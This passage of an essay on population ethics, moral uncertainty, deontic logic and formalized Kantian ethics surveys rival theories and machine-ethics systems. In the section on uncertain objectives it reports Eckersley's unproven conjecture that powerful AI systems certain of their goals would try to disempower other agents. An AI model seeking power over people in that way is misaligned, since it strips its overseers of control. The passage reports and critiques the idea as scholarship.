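In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Broome, Greaves and Ord, published a joint statement titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply it. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view.

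The first point is a substantive claim about a condition that many theorists had treated as required, so this is more than a request that philosophers discuss other topics for a while.

The signatories disagree about why it is true, but each accepts at least one of several arguments. Some distrust intuitions about the conclusion, because nobody can picture such large numbers, or because people may imagine a life "barely worth living" as one that is bad. Others think populations as large as Z may never be a real option, or that the idea of a life worth living is too unclear for the conclusion to guide anyone. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion.

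Another argument is that theories which seem to avoid the conclusion imply something very like it. Suppose a billion people have already lived at welfare 1. Adding A would raise the average to 1.10 and adding Z would raise it to 1.18, so in this case even the average view favours Z.

The statement is weaker evidence that theorems change minds than it may appear. Tännsjö had been defending the conclusion since 1991, and another signatory, Yew-Kwang Ng, had published an impossibility result in 1989. People who disagreed had no reason to sign, and Arrhenius's name is not on the list. Parfit is a better example of someone changing his mind, since he had named the conclusion and tried for decades to avoid it. In a 2017 paper he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because one can't reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". But Zuber and colleagues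 admit that he might never have agreed with their three points.

The statement also does not undermine Arrhenius's theorem. He had already replaced the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion with weak quality addition, because some people reject that requirement. Someone persuaded by the 29 signatories may still object to a population that contains a million people in agony.

The disagreement may sometimes not matter in practice. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears raise the possibility that every theory recommends the same policy, given the facts about climate change. The theories are less likely to agree about human extinction, because much of their disagreement concerns the number of lives at stake.

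### Putting rival theories on one scale

A person who finds a serious flaw in every theory may not be confident in any of them, but she still has to make decisions. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose treating uncertainty about moral theories much like uncertainty about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are, according to that theory. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by one's *credence* in that theory, meaning how likely one thinks the theory is to be true, and adds up the results. The sum is the option's *expected choiceworthiness*, and the best option is the one with the highest sum. This is the expected utility rule with moral theories in place of possible outcomes.

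Under this rule, a theory that seems unlikely can still decide a case if it implies that far more is at stake than its rivals do. People already reason this way about uncertain facts. The chance that someone will steal an unlocked bicycle on a given day may be below 5%, but most owners lock theirs anyway because it takes so little effort.

Averaging over moral theories is difficult because they don't share a unit. Greaves and Ord (2017) explain this with a small example in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*.

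| | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small population | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Large population | 16 | 25 | 400 |

Suppose someone has 50% credence in the total view and 50% in the average view. The large population is 200 better on the total view and 25 worse on the average view, so it seems to win by 1/2 × 200 − 1/2 × 25 = 87.5. But we could just as well multiply every number on the average view by a million. That wouldn't change how the view ranks populations, but the small population would now win easily. The same problem arose when we doubled Bob's scale in Harsanyi's theorem, though here the scales belong to theories instead of people.

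Greaves and Ord describe several ways to fix the exchange rate. One is to find something two theories agree on. For example, an extra year of health for someone alive today is valuable both on the total view and on a *person-affecting view* that counts only people who already exist. We can set the two values equal and work out everything else from there.

Another method gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, as the three friends' score sheet did. If there are only two options, every theory has the same amount at stake, so the option with more credence behind it always wins. This version of the method therefore discards the information about stakes that the rule was designed to use. Measuring the distance over a wider set of options avoids this problem, but someone has to choose that set.

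A third possibility is that the average view has many versions, which differ only in how much is at stake according to each, and that a person should divide her credence among them. Some philosophers add that she may divide it more or less as she likes, provided she settles on some division. Two people with the same credences in the total and average views could then make opposite choices without either being mistaken.

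### How large numbers take over

Greaves and Ord's main result holds for any fixed exchange rate between the theories' scales. Suppose a population has an average welfare of 100, and someone can add one person at 10. On the total view this is an improvement of 10, however many people there are already. On the average view it is a loss of 90 divided by the new number of people, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. With 1% credence in the total view, 99% in the average view, and a unit on each scale counting equally, adding the person has the higher expected value once there are about 900 people. If a unit on the average view's scale counts a million times as much, the population has to reach about 900 million.

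Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for extinction and for settling other planets. The amount at stake on the total view grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while the case for the opposite choice on the rival theories they consider stays below some fixed amount. So any nonzero credence in the total view is enough for it to determine the choice once the possible population is large enough.

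To see whether real populations are large enough, they assume that humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, and that the present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. On the total view, the expected gain is 70 trillion lives divided by 100,000, or 700 million lives, and the cost is equivalent to 7 million lives. The net gain of 693 million lives is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, if both views value the welfare of existing people equally. A person who divides her credence between these two views should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is above 1%.

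In Greaves and Ord's example of space settlement, the present generation gives up 10% of its quality of life for a century, and its descendants eventually live on 100,000 planets. The necessary credence is then about 1 in 100 million. They say that "all bets are off" with the equal-distance method and others like it.

Critical levels complicate this slightly. Having 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 5 is equivalent to having 50% in a view with a critical level of 1, so a blend of these views dominates. If the future lives were mediocre, or the person had a lot of credence in a high critical level, the blend could count strongly against a larger population.

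Averaging over theories therefore doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. Someone may find the conclusion absurd and give the total view a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she must still prefer a large enough population of lives barely above her blended critical level to any given population of excellent lives.

Greaves and Ord consider whether this refutes the rule, since nobody should let a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire govern what they do. They also discuss Nick Bostrom's case of an unarmed mugger who promises to use magic to give you any reward you name if you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, some reward would be large enough to make handing it over the better bet. They think the repugnant conclusion may resemble the mugger's offer, but that reducing extinction risk is more like insuring a house,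 because an honest inquirer's credence in the total view or a similar view should probably be at least 1%.

That floor is exactly the credence at which their extinction example balances, so on these figures the answer could go either way. They consider a million years a very conservative estimate, and a longer future would favour the sacrifice. But they grant that it isn't unreasonable to see even the extinction result as a reason to reject the rule.

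### Favourite theories, bargains and parliaments

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. This needs no exchange rate, but Greaves and Ord object that a person with 10% credence in her favourite theory might have to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse. Which theory is her favourite also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she has 40% credence in the total view and 60% in person-affecting views. If she counts the person-affecting views as one theory, that theory is her favourite. But the total view becomes her favourite if she splits the 60% between a view on which only past and present people matter (35%) and a view on which only people who will exist whatever she does matter (25%).

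Another approach treats the theories like parties to a negotiation, with a fallback if they don't agree. It picks the option with the largest product of the theories' gains over the fallback, giving more weight to theories with more credence. Doubling one theory's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor, so no exchange rate between theories is needed. Suppose a budget of $100 million can be spent on preventing extinction or on health care for people alive today, and each is all that matters on one of two theories. If each theory's gain is proportional to the money spent on its cause, and the fallback is to spend nothing, each cause gets a share equal to the credence in its theory. A 1% credence in the first theory then gives extinction prevention $1 million, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness might give it the whole budget.

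This seems a more sensible result, but it depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is to spend the whole budget on health care, any money for preventing extinction is a loss on the second theory, so the first gets nothing.

In a *moral parliament*, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates debate, trade favours and vote. Without trades, a majority vote between two theories gives the same result as the favourite-theory rule. Trading might let delegates for the total view win on extinction by giving way on small matters. How much they win depends on the parliament's rules, and Arrow's theorem applies to those rules too.

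Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid a common scale by having people rank the theories, with ties allowed. They leave the choice of theories to those who must approve an AI system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. In their example Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that exactly one dies and a 10% chance that both die. Stealing leads to 0.5 deaths on average, against 0.84 for waiting, but it breaks a duty not to steal. Someone has to decide whether that duty ranks above, below or level with the count of deaths, but nobody has to say how many deaths a theft is worth.

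### Objectives that leave room for doubt

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the theorems of population ethics already matter for some AI systems, such as a program that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and so trades off patients' life spans, quality of life and fertility. If the program's objective ranks every outcome, it must violate at least one of the conditions on Arrhenius's lists. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this, and neither does using a moral parliament that produces a complete ranking, because the theorems apply to any such ranking. Since people disagree about which condition to drop, he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes high-stakes decisions.

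Eckersley proposes objectives that are explicitly uncertain. One kind leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proved that whenever the conditions together imply a cycle, as with A, A+ and Z, at least two of the comparisons in it must be left undecided. The other kind assigns a probability to each possible ranking. Every ranking violates at least one condition, so if there are n conditions in the cycle, at least one of them has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

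Suppose a system gives equal probability to three views about A, A+ and Z.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Z | A+ | A |
| Average view | A | Z | A+ |
| Ranking by the best-off person | A+ | A | Z |

Each condition then has a 1/3 chance of being broken, which is as low as Eckersley's bound allows. But the probability is 2/3 that A+ is better than A, 2/3 that Z is better than A+, and 2/3 that A is better than Z. This is the same pattern as the three friends' votes on their holiday, with theories in place of friends, and a system that always picked the option more likely to be better would cycle in the same way.

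Eckersley suggests that a system should act only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a human. Here each population has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the system would ask, and the human would face the same three populations. He concedes that no way of acting under this kind of uncertainty is ideal. Still, a hospital may reasonably prefer a program that refers such cases to a doctor, who is accountable for the decision, over one that decides them without telling anyone.

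Eckersley's proposal works only if the system doesn't average over the three views. If designers put the views on a common scale and had the system maximize expected choiceworthiness, it would again have a complete ranking, to which the theorems would apply. The proposal therefore conflicts with the rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend, although both start from uncertainty about which theory is right.

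Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only if the other agents threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. Control over resources might help a system maximize either total or average welfare, so being unsure which to maximize doesn't obviously remove its reason to seek power.

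## Obligations that apply after a rule is broken: Chisholm's puzzle and the choice of a logic

Suppose Hal's duty not to steal does forbid him to take Carla's insulin, and he takes it anyway. He then ought to replace it. Philosophers call this second obligation a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it applies only once he has broken the first. Laws and moral codes contain many of them, including most rules about fines, apologies and compensation, because people often fail to do what they ought. But they are very hard to express in the best-known deontic logic.

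### The standard system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls standard deontic logic the benchmark for the field. The system starts from the ideal worlds described earlier and assumes that there is at least one. Op is true when p is true in every ideal world. Here ¬ means "not", and p → q means "if p, then q" only in the sense that it is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. The system has three main principles.

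- *Distribution*: from O(p → q) and Op, one may infer Oq. If p is true in every ideal world, and q is true in every ideal world where p is, then q is true in all of them.
- *No conflicts*: Op and O¬p cannot both be true, because no world contains both p and its opposite.
- *Necessitation*: every logical truth is obligatory. It ought to be the case that it either rains or doesn't, which is odd but does little harm.

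The ban on conflicting obligations is a substantive claim about morality. A woman who has promised to be in two places at noon may think she has two real obligations and can meet only one, but the system rules this out. If two obligations conflicted, there would be no ideal worlds. Every statement would then be trivially true in all ideal worlds, so everything would be obligatory.

### Jones and his neighbours

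In 1963 Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need his help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the most natural translation of Chisholm's four sentences about the case, with g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| | Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | Og |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
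| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | He doesn't go. | ¬g |

All four could easily be true together. But the standard system turns them into a contradiction in three steps.

5. Ot, from 1 and 2 by distribution.
6. O¬t, from 3 and 4 by ordinary logic.
7. Lines 5 and 6 cannot both be true, by the ban on conflicts.

The contradiction depends on translating sentences 2 and 3 differently, with O covering all of sentence 2 but only the second half of sentence 3. Translating them alike removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, whereas in English none of the four sentences follows from the others. If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4 alone, because a conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" would also follow. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it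 follows from sentence 1. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if Jones doesn't go" is true in all of them.

Giving up the ban on conflicts doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why, using a promise instead of Jones's errand. You ought to keep your promise, you won't keep it, and if you don't, you ought to apologise. Even without the ban, these premises imply that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

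### What Jones ought to do now

Two rules of inference produce the contradiction. *Factual detachment* lets us infer "it ought to be that q" from "p" and "if p, it ought to be that q". *Deontic detachment* allows the same conclusion when the first premise is "it ought to be that p" instead of "p". Jones ought not to phone his neighbours under the first rule, because he isn't going, but ought to phone them under the second, because he ought to be going. So anyone who repairs the logic has to decide whether what Jones ought to do follows from the facts, including his own failings, or from what he ought to have done.

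One of the most popular repairs, which Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, ranks worlds from better to worse. "If p, it ought to be that q" then means that q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. Suppose it is best that Jones phones ahead and goes, second best that he goes without phoning, worse that he stays at home without phoning, and worst that he phones and stays at home. All four of Chisholm's sentences are then true, and none is redundant. Jones ought to phone even though he will stay at home, because he phones in the best worlds overall.

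This keeps deontic detachment and gives up factual detachment. But if Jones can't draw any conclusion from sentence 3 when he stays at home, it is unclear what use the sentence is. Supporters of this approach usually answer with a restricted rule, under which he ought not to phone once it is *settled* that he isn't going, for example because the last bus has left.

Others keep factual detachment and say that sentence 2 describes only what would be ideal. The gentle murder example makes this hard to accept. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he is going to kill her, though he could still stop. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so by necessitation and distribution he ought to kill her.

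A third group of logicians attaches times to obligations. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. Until Friday you ought to keep the promise, whatever you are planning to do. Once Friday has passed and you have let her down, you ought to apologise. On this view, your failings affect what you ought to do only once it is too late to change them. This seems right for the promise, but Jones would phone before setting out, so he has to decide whether to phone before he has either gone or failed to go. The puzzle also arises when timing plays no part. For example, there ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood, and if there are none there ought to be no warning signs, but if there are dogs there ought to be signs.

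José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, you ideally ought to keep it but actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would let you escape an obligation just by deciding not to meet it.

Daniel Bonevac treats the conditionals as *defeasible*, meaning that they hold in normal circumstances and that further information can cancel conclusions drawn from them. When the two kinds of detachment clash, he gives priority to the facts, so Jones ought not to phone. But breaking an obligation doesn't cancel it. If you simply stay in bed, you have something to apologise for on Saturday, but not if your friend has released you from your promise. It is hard to mark this difference in a logic where the facts cancel the obligation to phone.

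*Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a rule as a pair, "if a, then b", rather than as a sentence that is true or false. The user puts in the facts and gets out the obligations. If the input is that Jones stays at home, the simplest version outputs that he ought to go and ought not to phone. If the user then feeds "Jones goes" back in, the rule that he ought to phone if he goes also applies, and the conflict returns. A later version avoids this by setting aside rules whose output clashes with the facts, which leaves only the obligation not to phone.

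According to *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), neither systems that allow only factual detachment nor those that allow only deontic detachment can justify rejecting the other rule.

### Ten miners and two shafts

In another well-known puzzle, detachment leads to bad advice even though nobody has broken a rule. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers can block only one shaft. If they block the one the miners are in, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and only one miner drowns.

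Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, which saves nine miners for certain, whereas blocking one saves five on average. But it also sounds true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so by factual detachment the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, although nobody can tell them which.

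Ranking worlds by the number of survivors gives the same bad advice, because in the best worlds the rescuers have blocked the right shaft. Ranking the options by what the rescuers know, and detaching an obligation only from a condition they know to be true, can give the sensible answer. Someone who thinks what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not, could keep factual detachment and say that blocking neither shaft is wrong but excusable. These are rival moral views about ignorance, and each goes with a different logic.

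### Whether the logic or the moral judgement comes first

These puzzles may be evidence that choosing a logic requires moral judgement. People who reject unrestricted factual detachment because of Doe already know that he ought not to kill his mother, and those who restrict it because of the miners already know that the rescuers should block neither shaft. Both groups look for a logic that yields the conclusion they already accepted.

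On a more favourable reading, the puzzles revealed a distinction that the word "ought" obscures. A friend might tell Jones, "You ought to go, and phone first, but if you really aren't going, don't phone." The advice is clear, but it combines a claim about what is best overall with a claim about what is best given that Jones fails to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people see the outstanding problems of deontic logic as a serious defect, and others as a challenge, "even an attractive one".

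Both readings seem right, because they apply to different parts of the problem. Hardly anyone disputes the judgement about Doe, so using it against a disputed rule of inference isn't circular. Chisholm's derivation also shows that nobody can accept his four sentences, the ban on conflicts and both kinds of detachment without restriction, but it doesn't determine which of these to restrict.

The answer can also depend on who is asking. Suppose the digital assistant that sends Jones's messages has good evidence that he is staying at home. If it reasoned only from what he ought to do, it would tell the neighbours he was coming, and they would wait for help that never arrived. The assistant can't make him go, so it can reasonably treat his absence as settled and send nothing. Jones can't use the same reasoning to excuse himself, because he could still go.

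### Trying out logics in a theorem prover

A programmer who wants a machine to follow such rules has to pick a logic or find a way to compare several. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework for comparing them. A survey by Parent and van der Torre offers many points of comparison, covering seven problem cases, including Chisholm's, and ten patterns of inference that a system might accept or reject, along with variants of these.

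LogiKEy uses existing theorem provers, such as Isabelle/HOL, which find and check proofs in higher-order logic, a very expressive language. Its users don't have to write a new prover for each deontic logic, because they can define the logic within higher-order logic by treating each sentence as a property that a world can have. They can enter the definitions of obligation given above, for the standard system or for ranked worlds, almost unchanged. The software can then search for a proof of a conclusion, or for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

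LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in it, and particular cases. One case study concerns European data protection law, under which a company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. If the company also ought to keep lawfully processed data, its obligations have the same structure as Chisholm's sentences. When the company violates the first rule, standard deontic logic produces a contradiction, but Lennart Åqvist's ranked-worlds logic, which LogiKEy includes, does not. By 2019 Benzmüller and colleagues had also implemented a version of Carmo and Jones's logic and begun experimenting with input/output logic.

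When a conclusion about a case looks wrong, users can change the theory or its underlying logic. This makes it much easier to see what a choice of logic commits them to. But someone still has to recognize wrong conclusions without the prover's help.

### When every action breaks a rule

Benzmüller and colleagues envision a separate ethical reasoner that checks the actions a system's planner proposes before the system carries them out. This check helps little when every available action breaks a rule. Two proposals from 2026 address this case.

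*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) drops the requirement that obligations never conflict. In its logic, an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without everything else becoming obligatory, partly because obligations apply only to simple statements and not to combinations of them. Each rule has a weight, and the system chooses the action whose violations have the smallest total weight.

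Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One rule, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist.

| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

If there is a cyclist, the car breaks a rule whatever it does. Engesser and Ciabattoni have it prepare for the worst case, so it doesn't move right. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have been better, so the advice depends, as in the miners case, on whether obligations follow from the facts or from the agent's beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni show that both views give the same advice if the designer writes the rules in terms of the car's beliefs, such as "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist", and those beliefs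 are accurate. A designer who writes the rules this way has in effect decided that question.

The same method works for Jones. If the rule about going has a weight of 5 and each rule about phoning has a weight of 1, then going and phoning has a penalty of 0, going unannounced 1, staying at home silently 5, and phoning but staying at home 6. The ranked-worlds logic gives the same order.

The car's action depends largely on the weights. If failing to make way for the emergency vehicle had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the car would move right and risk hitting the cyclist. Because the weights are added, enough minor rules could also outweigh a promise, whereas in standard deontic logic the traveller's promise to her sister ruled out Bangkok outright. Engesser and Ciabattoni call their approach "a sort of utilitarian perspective". They prove that existing optimization software can find the best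 action when the rules depend only on the agent's beliefs, but they have not yet built and tested the system.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, keep rules and values apart for as long as possible. Rules define a set of acceptable actions, and the system chooses the one that best promotes its values. The designer must still decide whether that set includes everything the rules don't forbid, or only what they explicitly permit or require.

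Sileno and Zurek treat a case where no action is acceptable as an unresolved conflict. Priorities among the rules may resolve it, or a person may have to step in. Otherwise the system uses its weighing of values to decide which rules to relax, until at least one action is acceptable. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the decision, because it counts as an action too. They only sketch the proposal and leave open how rules should be relaxed. It protects rules better than adding up weights does, because a value can't override a rule merely by having a large weight. But in the hardest cases it also depends on how someone has weighed the values.

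### Conflicts in a company's written principles

Developers of language models mostly write their rules in ordinary English. A *model specification* is a document describing how a company wants its models to behave, and developers use it in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the principles in these documents conflict.

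They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

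Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, using a scale written for that request. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a specification is flawed, since the companies want different things from their models. So Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed public one they could find at the time. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it complied. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

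| Source of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. When five models give very different answers, at least one will probably comply, so if all five fail, the specification may have made compliance impossible. Some of the cases the researchers read fit this explanation. For example, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. For some requests for risky information that might serve real research, answering broke the second principle and refusing broke the first.

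These percentages don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to produce conflicts. The judges disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of the answers. For example, one user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because it left out well-established science. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the principles rather than mistakes.

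In other cases every answer complied, although some were much more useful than others. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The specification did not distinguish between the two kinds of answer.

Where the written principles left room for choice, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. A company that leaves a conflict unresolved in its specification therefore still gets fairly consistent answers from its models, but those answers come from the rest of their training.

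## Kant's universal law written as a logic

The systems for machine ethics described so far start from rules that somebody has chosen, such as a duty not to steal or a duty to make way for an emergency vehicle. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people could instead work out their duties from one general principle. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, writes this principle as a logic that can evaluate actions "without built-in moral intuition", given enough facts about the world. This doesn't cross Hume's gap, because Kant's principle is itself a value premise. But if Olson is right, it is the only value premise a proof needs, so a proof could show that a particular act is wrong without assuming anything about the morality of similar acts.

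### Kant's test

Under Kant's principle, a person may act only on a *maxim* that she could also will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money." To test a maxim, she imagines a world in which everyone acts on it. She then asks whether she can will that world and still act on her maxim in it without contradicting herself, rather than whether she would like everyone to act that way.

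Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need of money did this, lenders would laugh at such promises, and his own would get him nothing. Hegel objected that a world without practices such as promising is not contradictory. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers that the contradiction is in the man's will, since he plans to use a promise while willing a world in which promises don't work.

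### From Karli's plan to a law for everyone

In Olson's version, Karli wants to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan. Her maxim is

For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has money to travel).

The operator *For* connects an action to its purpose. If a person acts on a maxim, she performs the action and wills the purpose, and the action causes the purpose. In this logic, nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.

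To turn the maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces its names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Anyone or anything named only in the action becomes "some". Jan appears only in the action, so the law is:

For every person x, if x wills that x has money to travel, then x makes a false promise to some person y.

The verdict rule then combines the facts with the assumptions that Karli wills the universal law and that she wills to act on her maxim. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. The first four lines of the table follow one from another, and the last comes from the maxim.

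| Karli wills that | Reason |
|---|---|
| Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise | She wills the universal law |
| Somebody makes a false promise | Fact: someone besides Karli wants travel money |
| No lender believes a promise to repay | Fact: lenders believe these promises only if nobody makes false ones |
| Her promise to Jan doesn't get her the money | Fact: a promise gets someone money only if the lender believes it |
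| Her promise to Jan does get her the money | She wills to act on her maxim |

The last two lines contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. None of the three facts mentions right or wrong.

However, the assumption about when lenders believe promises is false. People go on lending although some borrowers lie, and Olson acknowledges that the logic can't yet express words like "most" and "few". If a single false promise destroys all trust, then Karli's own promise to Jan is enough to destroy it. The contradiction then follows from her maxim alone, without the universal law that was supposed to be central to the test.

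Suppose instead that lenders believe promises as long as most borrowers are honest. The universal law is then necessary, but the verdict depends on how many people it covers. Olson's procedure replaces the names in a description and keeps the rest. A law about everyone who wants money to travel covers a large share of borrowers. If Karli describes her purpose as getting to a festival of lute-makers in Cardiff, the law may cover only a few dozen people, so most promises stay honest and the contradiction disappears. One could reply that lenders in a world with such a law would know about it and turn away anyone raising money for the festival, but this requires the further assumption that they know what the money is for.

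### Murder, neglect and self-sacrifice

Olson proves two more prohibitions. In one case, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. Under the universal law, anyone who wants a job over a rival murders that rival. Somebody else wants this job over Karli and would murder her for it, so killing Jan wouldn't make Karli secure in the job. By contrast, Olson argues that a surgeon may cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life, because this would still work if every surgeon did it, so there is no need to list surgery as an exception to a rule against harm.

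In the other case, Karli decides never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Olson supplies the fact that no one can live without some help, which means that Karli wills a world in which she isn't alive. A further rule says that willing anything requires being alive, and this produces the contradiction. Without that rule, the same facts yield no contradiction, and Karli may ignore everyone. (With the rule, she must help somebody at some point, although the logic defines obligation in such a way that she must do it in order to have leisure.)

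The logic has no way to say when something is true, so it can't distinguish being alive at the moment of decision from being alive afterwards. This causes trouble if we add the premise, which is hard to deny, that only the living can will things. A woman who gives her life to save a child must then be alive, because she wills the child's safety, and not alive, because she has died. Because of this contradiction, the logic would forbid every act of self-sacrifice, whatever its purpose. The same problem arises in ordinary cases. In the logic, acting on a maxim implies that its purpose comes about, so if we add the fact that Karli has no travel money yet, any plan to get some leads to a contradiction, including asking for a pay rise.

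Adding times to the logic would probably repair this. But we can tell it needs repair because we already know that asking for a pay rise is not wrong.

### Three meanings of "contradiction"

Olson's proofs rely on one of three readings of Kant that Korsgaard distinguishes. On the *logical* reading, a maxim fails if the action would be inconceivable in a world where everyone acted on that maxim. If false promises were universal, there would be no such thing as a promise. This test works for actions that depend on a convention, but not for violence. If every mother killed babies who cried at night so that she could sleep, killing would still be conceivable.

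On the *teleological* reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with a natural purpose. Kant argued this way against suicide out of self-love, because he took the purpose of self-love to be preserving life. Korsgaard objects that a suicidal person may not care whether nature's purposes succeed.

On the *practical* reading, which Korsgaard and Olson prefer, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose. This rules out Karli's plan to murder Jan for the job, which the logical reading allows, but only because Karli's purpose includes holding the job securely. Korsgaard, whose example Olson adapted, notes that if the purpose were simply for someone to be dead, killing would achieve it no matter how many people killed. She concedes that killing out of hatred or revenge is a hard case for her reading, and that it does not rule out suicide at all.

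Olson's rule about being alive would forbid suicide after all, but strangely, it would forbid murder out of hatred only if somebody wants the murderer dead. If Karli wants to murder Jan out of hatred, the universal law is that people murder whomever they want dead. When somebody wants Karli dead, she wills a world in which she dies, and the rule produces a contradiction. When nobody does, there is no contradiction, and she may kill Jan.

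Olson chose the practical reading partly because it handles difficult cases such as violence. That is a sensible reason, but a logic chosen partly to fit a judgement about murder can't provide independent support for that judgement. Korsgaard has a better argument, which doesn't depend on any verdict about murder. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within her power. Someone who wills an end, and at the same time wills a world in which her means to it fail, therefore contradicts herself in the sense that matters for action. Korsgaard also insists that the idea of rationality in the test must not already have moral content, since that would make Kant's argument circular.

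### Rival versions in a proof assistant

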